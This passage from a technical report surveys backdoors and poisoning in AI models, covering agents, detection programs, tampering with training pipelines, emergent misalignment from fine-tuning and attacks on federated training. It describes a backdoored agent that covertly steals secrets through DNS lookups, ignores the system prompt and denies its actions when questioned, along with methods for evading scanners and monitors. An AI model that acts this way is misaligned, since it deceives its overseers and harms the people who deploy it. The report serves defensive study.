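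Backdoors are more dangerous in agents because an agent can act on them. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, October 2026), two JFrog researchers trained an adapter that made Qwen3-8B steal a secret from the computer running the agent. Whenever the model had a tool for running commands, it stole the secret on the first turn of a conversation and then answered the user's question normally.

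The researchers ran the agent in a sandbox that blocked all network traffic except domain-name lookups, which computers use to find each other's addresses. The model hid the secret in those lookups. It behaved like an ordinary model in chats without tools, so a buyer who tested it only that way would have seen nothing unusual. The model's files were in safetensors format, which did not prevent any of this behavior.

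The attack worked in all 20 trials in which the system prompt told the model not to do it, and in 10 trials of direct questioning the model never described what it had done. These samples are small. An attack that failed 14 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. But the attack took only about three hours of training on one Apple laptop chip. The same researchers cite another 2026 demonstration in which a planted phrase made a coding agent send out secret files, after training that cost less than $50.

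Haryati and Zychlinski found that the best controls were outside the model. A sandbox that looked up only approved domains stopped the theft, and the attempt showed up in its log of refused lookups. Fake secrets can also expose an agent that tries to send them out. A team should run such tests with the same kinds of tools the agent will have when deployed.

### How TrojAI searched for backdoors

TrojAI, the US intelligence research program whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote, began in 2020. It focused on finding backdoors by examining finished models because buyers often have no access to training data. In each round, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave research teams a mixture of clean and backdoored models, then tested their detectors on models the teams hadn't seen.

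Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights without running the model. A team first collects many models of the same kind and labels each one clean or backdoored. For every block of weights, it calculates features such as the average, the extremes and measures of the block's overall structure. It then trains a classifier on those features and uses it to classify a new model.

A simpler variant uses the weights themselves as features. It subtracts a clean reference model's weights, selects the 1,000 weights that best separate clean from backdoored models, and adds up the evidence from each. The table compares the two methods using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a backdoored model a higher score than a clean one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

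| Task | Weight statistics | Selected weights | Best other entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object detection, round 10 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image recognition, round 11 | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Malware detection, round 12 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Object detection, round 13 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, round 14 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, round 15 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
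| Reinforcement learning, round 16 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Malware detection, round 17 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Malware detection, round 18 | 0.72 | – | – |

The results are impressive for methods that never run the model, but success on one task didn't guarantee success on the next. In round 13, the selected-weights method did barely better than guessing on a task it had handled well in round 10, possibly because round 13 used more varied triggers.

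How well these methods detect backdoors also depends on whether the models share a starting point. Reordering a network's units doesn't change what it does, so the same backdoor can appear in different places in two models trained from scratch. Sorting the weights by size raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of small image classifiers. But for models fine-tuned from a shared starting point, where the order already matched, sorting lowered one score from 1.00 to 0.80. A buyer can therefore check a model for backdoors much more effectively by comparing it with a clean model from which it was derived.

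A detector with a high AUC can still give a buyer many false alarms. Suppose it catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. If 10 of the 10,000 models on a hub have a backdoor, the detector will catch nine of them and flag 999 clean models. That false alarm rate would be acceptable for choosing which models to examine more closely, but not for rejecting models automatically.

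Trigger inversion works backward from the behaviour to the trigger. For an image classifier, the detector considers one possible target label *y* at a time and looks for a small change *t* that makes the model give that label to many different images. In simplified form, it minimizes

error(*f*(*x* + *t*), *y*) + *λ* × size(*t*)

where *f* is the model, *x* is an image, and *λ* sets how strongly the search favours small changes. Turning a stop sign into a speed-limit sign normally takes a large change. If a tiny patch does it for every image, the model probably has a backdoor.

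Reese and colleagues judge that this was arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as models grew. It also gives the buyer a trigger to check, whereas weight analysis gives only a score. However, the detector has to run a new search for every model it examines.

Some of the triggers that a backdoor scan finds are accidental. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may label any animal on grass a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut even though nobody planted it. The buyer has good reason to fix both planted and accidental triggers, but finding one doesn't prove that the supplier was dishonest.

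### Why language models are harder

In TrojAI's tests, weight analysis detected backdoors less reliably in larger models. A backdoor in a large model can consist of many small weight changes, each within the normal range. Larger models also have more weights to compare, so the detector needs more example models to learn from, and large language models are expensive to train. Reese and colleagues caution that differences between architectures may explain part of the trend.

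Trigger inversion is difficult for text because tokens, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted in small steps. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 possible three-token triggers, and checking 1,000 per second would take more than 30,000 years. Practical methods narrow the search, but they usually require the defender to have some idea of the behaviour the trigger causes. A trigger can also be a topic or a situation, like the availability of a tool in the JFrog experiment, which has no fixed wording to recover. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

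Removing a backdoor is also difficult. TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity, which multiplies the proportional fall in attack success rate by the share of the model's general ability that remains. The best entry for language models scored 0.52, about what a method would score if it halved the attack's success rate without harming the model. Two entries left their models scoring about 25 percent or lower on a four-choice knowledge test, which is no better than guessing.

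More recent work suggests that some backdoors in models that use tools can be detected. Pallakonda and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called SilentCall to send out passwords after a certain date, and it did so in at least 99.6 percent of triggered requests. Haryati and Zychlinski report that three methods could still detect the backdoor: monitoring the agent's tool calls, sampling its answers with more randomness than usual, and examining the distribution of its weights. The added randomness may reveal a planted response that the model would normally produce only after the trigger. These methods succeeded against a known kind of backdoor, so the result doesn't show how they would perform against one designed to avoid them.

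### Open weights and closed models

Supporters of open weights argue that users can inspect the model and keep an unchanging copy. Critics reply that users rarely know what data the supplier used and that inspection may not find a backdoor. The same questions apply to a closed model that customers fine-tune through its provider's service.

| Question | Open weights | Closed model with hosted fine-tuning |
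| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the buyer inspect the weights? | Yes | No |
| Can the buyer keep a fixed copy? | Yes | No |
| Does the buyer know the training data? | Seldom, though K2 published much of its data | Seldom |
| Can loading the model run code on the buyer's machines? | Yes, in some formats | No, because there is no file to load |
| Who receives the fine-tuning data? | Only the buyer, if it trains on its own machines | The provider |

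At present, the ability to keep a fixed copy is probably a stronger argument for open weights than the ability to inspect them. Buyers can't reliably rule out a backdoor in a large language model, but they can test the same file again when someone publishes a better detector or reports a trigger. The provider of a closed model may change the version before anyone can investigate. However, a provider that finds a backdoor can repair a closed model for every customer at once, while copies of an open model stay in use for years.

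Running a model locally also lets the buyer decide what it may be used for. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with hosted models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). A local model can therefore be useful in an emergency, but its weights may still contain a backdoor.

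Closed models have fewer problems with impersonation and malicious files, but buyers still have to trust training they can't see. A dishonest provider also wouldn't need a specially built base model to steal fine-tuning data, because customers upload that data to the provider. A contract can limit what the provider does with the data, but buyers have few ways to check compliance.

For an open model, the most defensible choice is a weights-only file from the original developer, with a pinned revision and no custom code that the team hasn't read. Using a re-upload from an unknown account needs a stronger reason, because the team has to trust both the original developer and whoever changed the model. With a closed model, the team can run the same tests before and after fine-tuning and repeat them whenever the provider changes the version. An agent built on either kind of model should have only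 the permissions its task requires.

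## Training code, clusters, checkpoints and fine-tuning jobs

Someone with write access to the training pipeline can change a model without publishing a web page or uploading a file. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a study of fully transparent language models, describes a malicious insider as someone at an otherwise honest developer who has access to some of the data, code or weights. The insider has to get past code review, data audits, access restrictions and pre-release tests.

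Staff are the obvious insiders, and an intruder with a stolen staff account has the same access. Cloud operators run the machines, so they may be able to change memory or storage without an account on the developer's systems. Other customers of the same cloud first have to break through the isolation between customers. AI agents now write much of the code used in training, so an agent that makes a mistake or follows an instruction planted by an attacker can change the same files an engineer can.

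### What write access can change

The table lists the main targets. Most of the visibility entries are inferences from what each component does, because few experiments have measured them.

| Target | What an attacker could do | Trace in the loss curve | Trace in tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data loader | Add or alter examples after the data checks | Slight if few examples change | Only if a test covers the planted behaviour |
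| Data order | Plant a backdoor with unaltered examples | Hard to tell from normal variation | Only if a test contains the trigger |
| Configuration | Change the learning rate or the mix of sources | Often clear for the learning rate, slight for the mix | Broad damage shows, narrow changes may not |
| Loss code | Train a second, hidden task | None if the code reports only the normal loss | Only if a test contains the trigger |
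| Random seeds | Choose favourable starting weights or data order | Looks like an ordinary run | Usually none |
| Optimizer state | Push the weights in a chosen direction after a restart | A spike if the change is large | Only if accuracy falls |
| Saved checkpoint | Replace or edit the model | None after training ends | Only what the tests cover |
| Evaluation code | Hide failures | None | The results are false |

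Loss code is a particularly good target for attackers because it also produces the loss value that engineers monitor. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 attack that planted backdoors through loss code without changing the dataset.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) shows that changing the order of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor in an image classifier. Each training step moves the weights according to the average gradient of a small batch of examples. The attacker works out what gradient a batch of images with the backdoor trigger would produce, then looks for ordinary images that together produce nearly the same one. When the attacker had full access to the model and used batches of 32 images, this worked about as well as adding poisoned images. Every image in the dataset was genuine, so checking hashes or carefully reviewing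 the images would not have revealed the attack.

### Tampering that leaves the files looking clean

*(A)iSpy* demonstrates a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, widely used software for training and running models. Such programs accept outside extensions because no single developer can support every kind of processor. In ONNX Runtime, an extension can read and change gradients just before they update the weights.

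The attack needs an accomplice to get one poisoned image into the training data. The image contains the backdoor trigger and a faint noise pattern that the extension is programmed to detect. When the extension detects the pattern, it removes the noise, saves the image and inserts it into later batches (200 by default). It also multiplies the image's gradient by five. The image therefore has about as much influence as 1,000 ordinary appearances, while its gradient stays within the normal range.

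| Training set for the image classifier | Attack success with one poisoned image | With the extension as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% |

These figures come from a Python prototype, and a version inside ONNX Runtime gave almost identical results. Five malware scanners, whose rules don't cover this kind of attack, didn't identify the extension as malicious. A monitor based on timing and summary statistics did no better than guessing. The exported model had the same number of operations and file size as a clean one.

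The backdoor was still in the weights, however. Rahaman and colleagues say their extension doesn't hide a crude trigger from tools that inspect finished models, though a subtler trigger got past three such tools. They tested the backdoor only on image classifiers. PyTorch, another common training framework, gives extensions less access than ONNX Runtime does. That limits a stranger who publishes a malicious package more than it limits an insider, who may be able to edit the training script.

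An attacker can also target the random numbers a model uses. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the function that supplies random noise to an image generator, without changing any weights. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and SDXL, each model produced the attacker's chosen image in all 100 trials when the user entered the prompt the attacker had prepared for. With other prompts the attacker had much less control. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, images made from the same fixed noise scored 0.222 at the usual settings, compared with 0.109 when the noise was truly random.

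This attack happens after training, when the model is running. Training also relies on random numbers, for example in dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step. *Dropout Attacks* (2023) describes an attack in which the attacker chooses which units to switch off. It is hard to detect because the dropout layer still does what it should, and bad data or an ordinary bug could just as easily explain the model's misbehavior.

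You et al. recommend hardware that draws random numbers from quantum processes. In their tests, this restored normal variety, partly because they passed the new numbers straight to the model, bypassing the compromised function. An attacker who can replace one function on a machine may also be able to replace the code that reads the hardware. For training, a more useful precaution is to record the random numbers or their seeds so that someone can check them later, as *Dropout Attacks* also suggests.

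### Checkpoints as assets

Checkpoints are targets for both theft and sabotage. An attacker who can overwrite one can sabotage the model without tampering with the training process. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, warns of model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. If the attacker starts from a stolen copy of the real model, the two models may score almost the same on every routine test.

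A rollback attack requires no training. Suppose a team removes a dangerous behaviour in its final week of work, and an insider then releases the checkpoint from the week before. The file is genuine and has a valid hash, so only a record of which checkpoint the team approved would show that it is the wrong one.

Direct edits to a model's weights can be too small to change its test scores noticeably, so normal scores can't rule out an edit. In another *(A)iSpy* experiment, the extension hid five training settings, such as the learning rate, in the finished weights of language models with up to 7 billion parameters. It spread each of 14 bits over 1,024 weights and changed each weight by no more than half a millionth. Perplexity moved by at most 0.0024, and the researchers recovered every bit in all 57 runs. The paper probably overstates the value of the stolen settings, because it compares them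 with settings picked at random, and a competent rival would choose better ones.

An attacker can also alter the optimizer state saved with the weights. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps a running average of recent gradients and typically retains 90 percent of it at each step. A false value planted in that average would push the weights in the attacker's direction when training resumed, then fade to less than 1 percent of its original size within 44 steps. By the next checkpoint, the optimizer state could look normal even though the weights had moved. This is an inference from how Adam works, and it is an open question whether such a push could plant a useful backdoor.

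OWASP advises developers to record checksums of the approved weights after training and compare them before deployment. This catches later changes, but if an insider edits a checkpoint before the system hashes it, every check will pass, as with labels poisoned before hashing. Hashing the checkpoint immediately doesn't help against a malicious extension, because the weights are already wrong when the program first saves them.

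### Why fine-tuning needs its own analysis

A fine-tuning dataset may contain only a few thousand records, so each one makes up a much larger share of the training data than a web page does in pretraining. But the small size also helps defenders, because one person can read 6,000 records in 50 hours at 30 seconds each.

Reading fine-tuning data may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including suggestions of violence, which they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of harmful answers was 20 percent on eight questions selected for their interesting results, but 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

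Later in 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect from bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Subtly wrong answers, which are harder for reviewers to catch, had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones. When the team mixed good and bad data, misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health answers or 75 percent of the code was bad. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a sharp drop in both accuracy and safety when 10 percent of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data was wrong.

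None of these percentages can be treated as a safe limit, because mixing in good data can hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) combined insecure code with ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the researchers told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the bad examples, the rate was 25.0 percent. With the same instruction and only 20 percent insecure code, the rate was still 22.3 percent. In effect, the format had become an unintended trigger.

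Further training on good data also looks more effective than it is. Wang and colleagues reduced a misaligned model's misalignment rate to 0.1 percent with 120 examples of secure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that very quick recoveries in its own experiments were largely due to differences in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and aligned again. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 good examples and still got misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time with the Python format, about ten times the rate without it. Even at that low rate, a service with millions of users would often produce misaligned answers.

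### Which models are susceptible

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice affected all 12. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026), the latest large comparison, covers eight open models and 13 datasets. It scores each model from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour). Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001, and the scores had no clear link to model size.

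The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Domingues and colleagues tested nothing larger than 70 billion parameters, so they couldn't have detected an effect that begins at 200 billion. Their models also gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions after training on insecure code, and the high scores came mostly from other datasets. If insecure code has little effect on a small model, that doesn't mean the model is safe to fine-tune on any data.

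The extreme scores also need some caution. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been plain errors. The fine-tuning method left important parts of 48 of Qwen's 64 layers unchanged, which may explain why fine-tuning barely affected the model. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

Stopping fine-tuning early may help avoid misalignment. In five of the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier checkpoint that had learned at least 90 percent of the task and showed no significant misalignment. They found no such checkpoint in the medical advice runs, where the task and the harm are too closely related. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules on one dataset but found no strong case of a model that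 fitted the data equally well and behaved better.

### Fine-tuning services

With a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer supplies the data and the provider holds the weights. Each can harm the other, and both see only part of the process. A customer may try to remove the model's safeguards or unknowingly upload records that someone else has poisoned. The provider's staff could train from the wrong checkpoint or change the settings, and the customer would have no direct way to check.

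Wang and colleagues warn that wrong but innocent-looking data could get past a provider's screening, and Dubiński and colleagues showed that obviously dangerous data can too. They used OpenAI's service to train models on recipe collections in which up to 30 percent of the recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous, the trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip.

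The provider can more easily look inside the model. Wang and colleagues found that an internal feature linked to toxic characters became more active when only 5 percent of the data was bad, although the model still passed their misalignment test. The customer knows what the data looks like and can test the model with prompts that resemble it. As customers of OpenAI's service, Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't stop training early because they had no access to intermediate checkpoints, so they cut the learning rate to 3 percent of the default. This removed 76.5 percent of GPT-4o's misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of its performance on the task.

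### Controls inside the pipeline

Separating write permissions prevents one person from changing the data, the code and the tests that would reveal the change. A training job should be able to add checkpoints but not overwrite old ones, and the people who write the training code shouldn't control the evaluation code. This slows repairs, since even a one-line fix at night needs a second person, and a team of three may be too small to separate the roles. OWASP also suggests confidential computing, which uses hardware features to hide data and weights while a program is using them. This can keep out cloud operators, but it makes faults harder for engineers to diagnose.

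A team can review configurations quickly because the files are short. It can also set the job to start only if its configuration matches the approved version. The review should include the list of runtime extensions, and the team should turn off any extension interface it doesn't use. A reviewer can approve a harmful extension by name without knowing what it does, so the review works best when the list is short.

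An append-only log records a hash of each checkpoint as soon as the program saves it, along with the time and the hash of the previous entry. Nobody can then replace or reorder checkpoints without leaving a mismatch, provided the training staff don't administer the log. Hashing takes little compute, but the checkpoints take up a lot of space. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the weights take about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, and Adam's two running averages take another 256 gigabytes at four bytes each. A hundred checkpoints would fill 32 terabytes.

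The team can check for tampering between two checkpoints, which the log alone can't rule out, by loading the first checkpoint, repeating the recorded steps and comparing the result with the second. Repeating 1 percent of Olmo 3's training would cost about $27,500 at the rental price its developers used. If a run has 1,000 segments and an attacker tampered with 100 of them, repeating 30 chosen at random has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of those 100, but the chance falls to 3 percent if the attacker tampered with only one segment. The team should therefore always repeat the segments just before release and just after any restart, and choose the rest at random.

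Repeating a training run may not give exactly the same result, even without tampering, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. On a machine that keeps four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences grow over many steps. Hashes of the two results then won't match, so the team has to decide how much difference to accept, and an attacker can try to stay within that limit. Software settings that fix the order of operations reduce the problem but usually slow training.

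Repeating a training run on the same compromised software could also reproduce the tampering and appear to confirm the result. Rahaman and colleagues suggest using independent software instead, but this increases the harmless differences between the two runs. If malicious loss code is part of the approved code, it would pass this check on any system, so someone still has to read the approved code.

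Fine-tuning jobs are the best place to start, because they are short enough to repeat in full. Schreiber and Goldstein's jobs took only 43 steps each. The team should repeat each job with the same seed, since three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned with one seed and not with the other. It should then compare the answers, as well as the weights, of the models from the original and repeated runs.

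## Untrusted participants in federated and decentralized training

In federated learning, the developer doesn't have the training data, so it can't check a training job by repeating it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed this method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* so that phones could train a shared model without uploading their owners' data. Each phone trains a copy of the model and sends back only the change in its weights. Some language model projects now use volunteers' machines in a similar way, which lets strangers change the model's weights directly.

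### Federated averaging and model replacement

In each round of federated averaging, a server sends the current weights *w* to a random selection of clients. Client *k* trains on its own *n*ₖ examples and returns the change Δₖ. The server then computes

new *w* = *w* + *η* × (Σ *n*ₖΔₖ) / (Σ *n*ₖ)

where *η* is the server's learning rate. If 100 clients have equally many examples and *η* is 1, each client's change counts for 1 percent. But nothing in the formula limits how large a change a client can send.

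Model replacement exploits this. The attacker trains a backdoored model *w*\* and sends 100 × (*w*\* − *w*). Suppose the attacker wants to move one weight from 0.50 to 0.80. The attacker reports a change of 30, while the other 99 clients report changes averaging 0.001. The server adds (30 + 0.099)/100, or about 0.301, and the weight becomes 0.801. The attack works best late in training because, as *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) explains, the honest changes then mostly cancel out.

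*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that one attacker in one round could give the shared model 100 percent accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction test with 80,000 participants, 8 attackers were enough to reach 50 percent backdoor accuracy. The same result took 400 attackers when they could only poison their own data.

The obvious defence is to limit the size of each update. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested clipping, which replaces Δ with

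Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/*M*)

where ‖Δ‖ is the update's length across all weights and *M* is the limit. In the one-weight example, a limit of 0.05 turns the attacker's 30 into 0.05, which moves the weight by only 0.0005. The attacker would need 600 rounds to reach 0.80, even if no honest client pushed back.

Sun and colleagues trained a handwriting classifier with 30 clients per round, one of them always malicious. Limiting the norm of each client's update to 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, although adding a little random noise to the updates helped. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping cut a backdoor's accuracy from 90 to 26 percent on an image task, but three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60 to 70 percent of the time.

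Results from these early studies also differ on how many attackers are needed. Sun and colleagues found that attacks weakened when fewer than 1 percent of clients were malicious. In a service with 10 million phones, 1 percent would be 100,000 phones. The eight attackers among 80,000 were only 0.01 percent. One likely reason for the difference is that Sun and colleagues gave honest clients correctly labeled examples of the images the attacker wanted misclassified, so honest training kept repairing the damage. Honest training doesn't counteract the attack this way when the attacker picks a rare trigger.

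### Robust aggregation

Clipping limits an update's size but not its direction. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that is less sensitive to a few extreme values. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no rule based on a weighted sum can tolerate even one client that can send arbitrary updates.

The coordinate median takes the middle reported value for each weight. The trimmed mean also treats each weight separately. As *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines it for *m* clients, it removes the largest and smallest share *β* of the values and computes

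trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2*β*)*m*)

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. If *f* of the *n* clients may be malicious, each update gets the score

*S*(*i*) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖

where the sum covers the *n* − *f* − 2 updates closest to Δᵢ. The server applies only the update with the lowest score. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) gives the rule in this form and notes that it requires *n* ≥ 2*f* + 3.

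| Rule | What the server does with 100 updates | Malicious clients the theory allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | Adds them and divides by 100 | 0 |
| Coordinate median | Takes the middle value of each weight | 49 |
| Trimmed mean, *β* = 0.1 | Drops the 10 highest and 10 lowest values, averages the other 80 | 10 |
| Krum | Keeps the one update nearest its neighbours | 48 |

An aggregation rule can stay within its limit and still give a bad result. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest clients report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers report −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction. In a test with ten clients, one of them an attacker, Krum chose the attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds.

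### When honest clients differ

The mathematical guarantees are strongest when all clients draw their data from the same source. For a slightly modified Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that the squared distance between the chosen update and the honest average is at most *κ* times the honest clients' own average squared distance from it, where

*κ* = 6 × (1 + *f*/(*n* − 2*f*))

With 100 clients, *κ* is 6.75 for 10 attackers and 18 for 40. The bound is useful if honest updates are nearly identical. If one client writes legal contracts and another writes text messages, their updates are far apart, and an attacker can do a lot of damage without exceeding the bound.

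Robust rules can also discard honest clients' updates when no one is attacking. Suppose 30 of 100 clients write in a language the others don't use, and one weight matters only for that language. Those 30 report a change of 1 and the other 70 report 0. The average is 0.3, but the median is 0, so the model never learns from the minority. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), cited in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), found that the plain average was more robust than the robust rules when clients' data differed and attackers could only change labels. A server's operator should therefore choose a rule based on what an attacker can change, and plain averaging may be right if clients can't alter the training software.

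Small, persistent attacks exploit the same variation. If honest changes to a weight range from −1 to 1, an attacker who reports 0.5 every round never looks unusual. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes this gradual approach as more realistic than model replacement, but notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as the model trains on other clients' data.

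Newer attacks also need less cooperation between clients. *DOPA* (2025) uses a single client, and *XFED* (2026) uses several that don't coordinate. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (October 2026) concludes that defences' guarantees often weaken when clients' data differ strongly or when attackers collude or adapt to the defence.

### Hiding updates from the server

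All these rules require the server to see each client's update, which is a privacy problem because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the total of the updates. In a simple version, two clients agree on a secret random number, and one adds it to its update while the other subtracts it. If their updates are 3 and 5 and the secret is 40, the server receives 43 and −35. It can add these to get the correct total, 8, but neither message alone reveals a client's update.

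Secure aggregation gives the server only the total of the clients' updates, so the server can't compute a median or a Krum score. It can't clip individual updates either, so it has to rely on clients to clip their own, and an attacker can skip that step. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that secure aggregation also prevents the server from tracing a bad update to the client that sent it.

A range proof, which shows cryptographically that a hidden number lies within a limit, would solve part of the problem by letting a client prove that its update is small without revealing it. Sun and colleagues suggested this in 2019, when efficient versions for secure aggregation were still a research problem. Even a perfect range proof would only enforce clipping, so a small malicious update would still pass.

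Another compromise is to hide updates within groups of, say, ten clients and apply a robust aggregation rule to the group totals. The server learns less about each client, but one attacker can corrupt a whole group's total. With 100 clients in ten groups, five attackers in different groups could corrupt half the totals. A hospital network with a dozen known members might reasonably choose to inspect individual updates, while a keyboard app with millions of users has a much stronger case for hiding them.

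### Language models trained over the internet

Decentralized projects train language models on machines that different people own. The training text is usually public, so the projects have less need to hide updates and can inspect them. The table lists the main runs.

| Run | Training | Who could contribute | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Approved participants | Approval in advance |
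| Consilience, Nous Research | 40 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants | Approval in advance |
| INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect | Reinforcement learning, 32 billion parameters | Anyone with suitable hardware | Verification of generated answers |
| Covenant-72B, on the Templar network | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | Anyone with suitable hardware | Scoring of submitted updates |
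| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | Anyone whose machine passed admission | Check for an unmodified program |

Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the network used for Consilience has also trained a 36-billion-parameter model. These models are still small by industry standards. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts the gap in computing power between decentralized and centralized training at about a thousandfold. It doesn't list Covenant-72B, but that model barely narrows the gap, because it took only about 1.6 times as much computation as Consilience, going by parameters multiplied by tokens.

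Covenant-72B is nevertheless good enough to be worth attacking. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 67.1 percent on a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B.

### Scoring submitted updates

Covenant-72B used low-communication training, which is close to federated averaging. Each participant trained for 30 steps on at least eight high-end processors, then uploaded the change in its weights, compressed more than 146-fold. Each round averaged the changes from up to 20 participants. Without a defence, an attacker could replace the model by multiplying its own change by 20.

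The project had two defences against this. It scaled updates relative to their median size, so no single update could dominate. It also ran a scoring system called Gauntlet, in which a validator applied a participant's update to the model and measured how much the loss fell on a small batch of text. To save time, the validator scored only some participants each round and kept a running ranking. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates and 16.9 had theirs included.

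Gauntlet also checks for copied work. Each participant must train on an assigned portion of the data, so their update should lower the loss more on that portion than on other text. If the loss falls by 0.002 on the assigned text and 0.001 elsewhere, the participant probably did the work. If the figures are reversed, the participant may have copied someone else's update and gets a negative score.

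Lower loss on ordinary text doesn't rule out a backdoor. An attacker could train honestly on the assigned text but add a few examples containing a rare trigger, which the validator's batches would almost certainly lack. With 20 contributors, that attacker would supply 5 percent of the round's average, a larger share than the single attacker had in the handwriting test. No one has shown that this attack would work on a 72-billion-parameter model, but the scoring system isn't designed to catch it.

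### Attacks on a split model

In pipeline-parallel training, each machine holds only some of the model's layers. It receives intermediate values, called activations, from the machine before it and passes its results to the next. Gradients travel back through the machines in reverse order. A bad value can therefore spread through the model before any averaging takes place.

In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) measured the damage to a 600-million-parameter model spread over 128 workers when a quarter of them were malicious. The final loss was about 3.82 without an attack, 11.76 when malicious workers sent zeros instead of activations, and about 7.68 when they sent noise that resembled normal values.

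Their defence places trusted machines between stages to compare each signal with a moving average of recent ones. It caught every malicious worker in both of those attacks and kept the loss near 3.82. But it missed workers who flipped the signs of some gradients, which raised the loss to as much as 3.99. That means about 19 percent higher perplexity than a loss of 3.82, which would be a poor result for an expensive run, though the researchers consider the remaining harm limited.

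The defence also requires all workers to be honest for the first 1,000 steps and every stage to have an honest majority. Assigning workers to stages at random helps secure those majorities if the stages are large. According to the researchers' formula, seven stages of 100 workers each can include about 240 malicious workers in total and still have a 95 percent chance of an honest majority in every stage. The formula gives no guarantee for the 16 stages of eight workers in their main experiment.

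False alarms can also be a problem. In one test on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, five of every eight workers the defence flagged were honest. A project that pays contributors would lose many of them at that rate.

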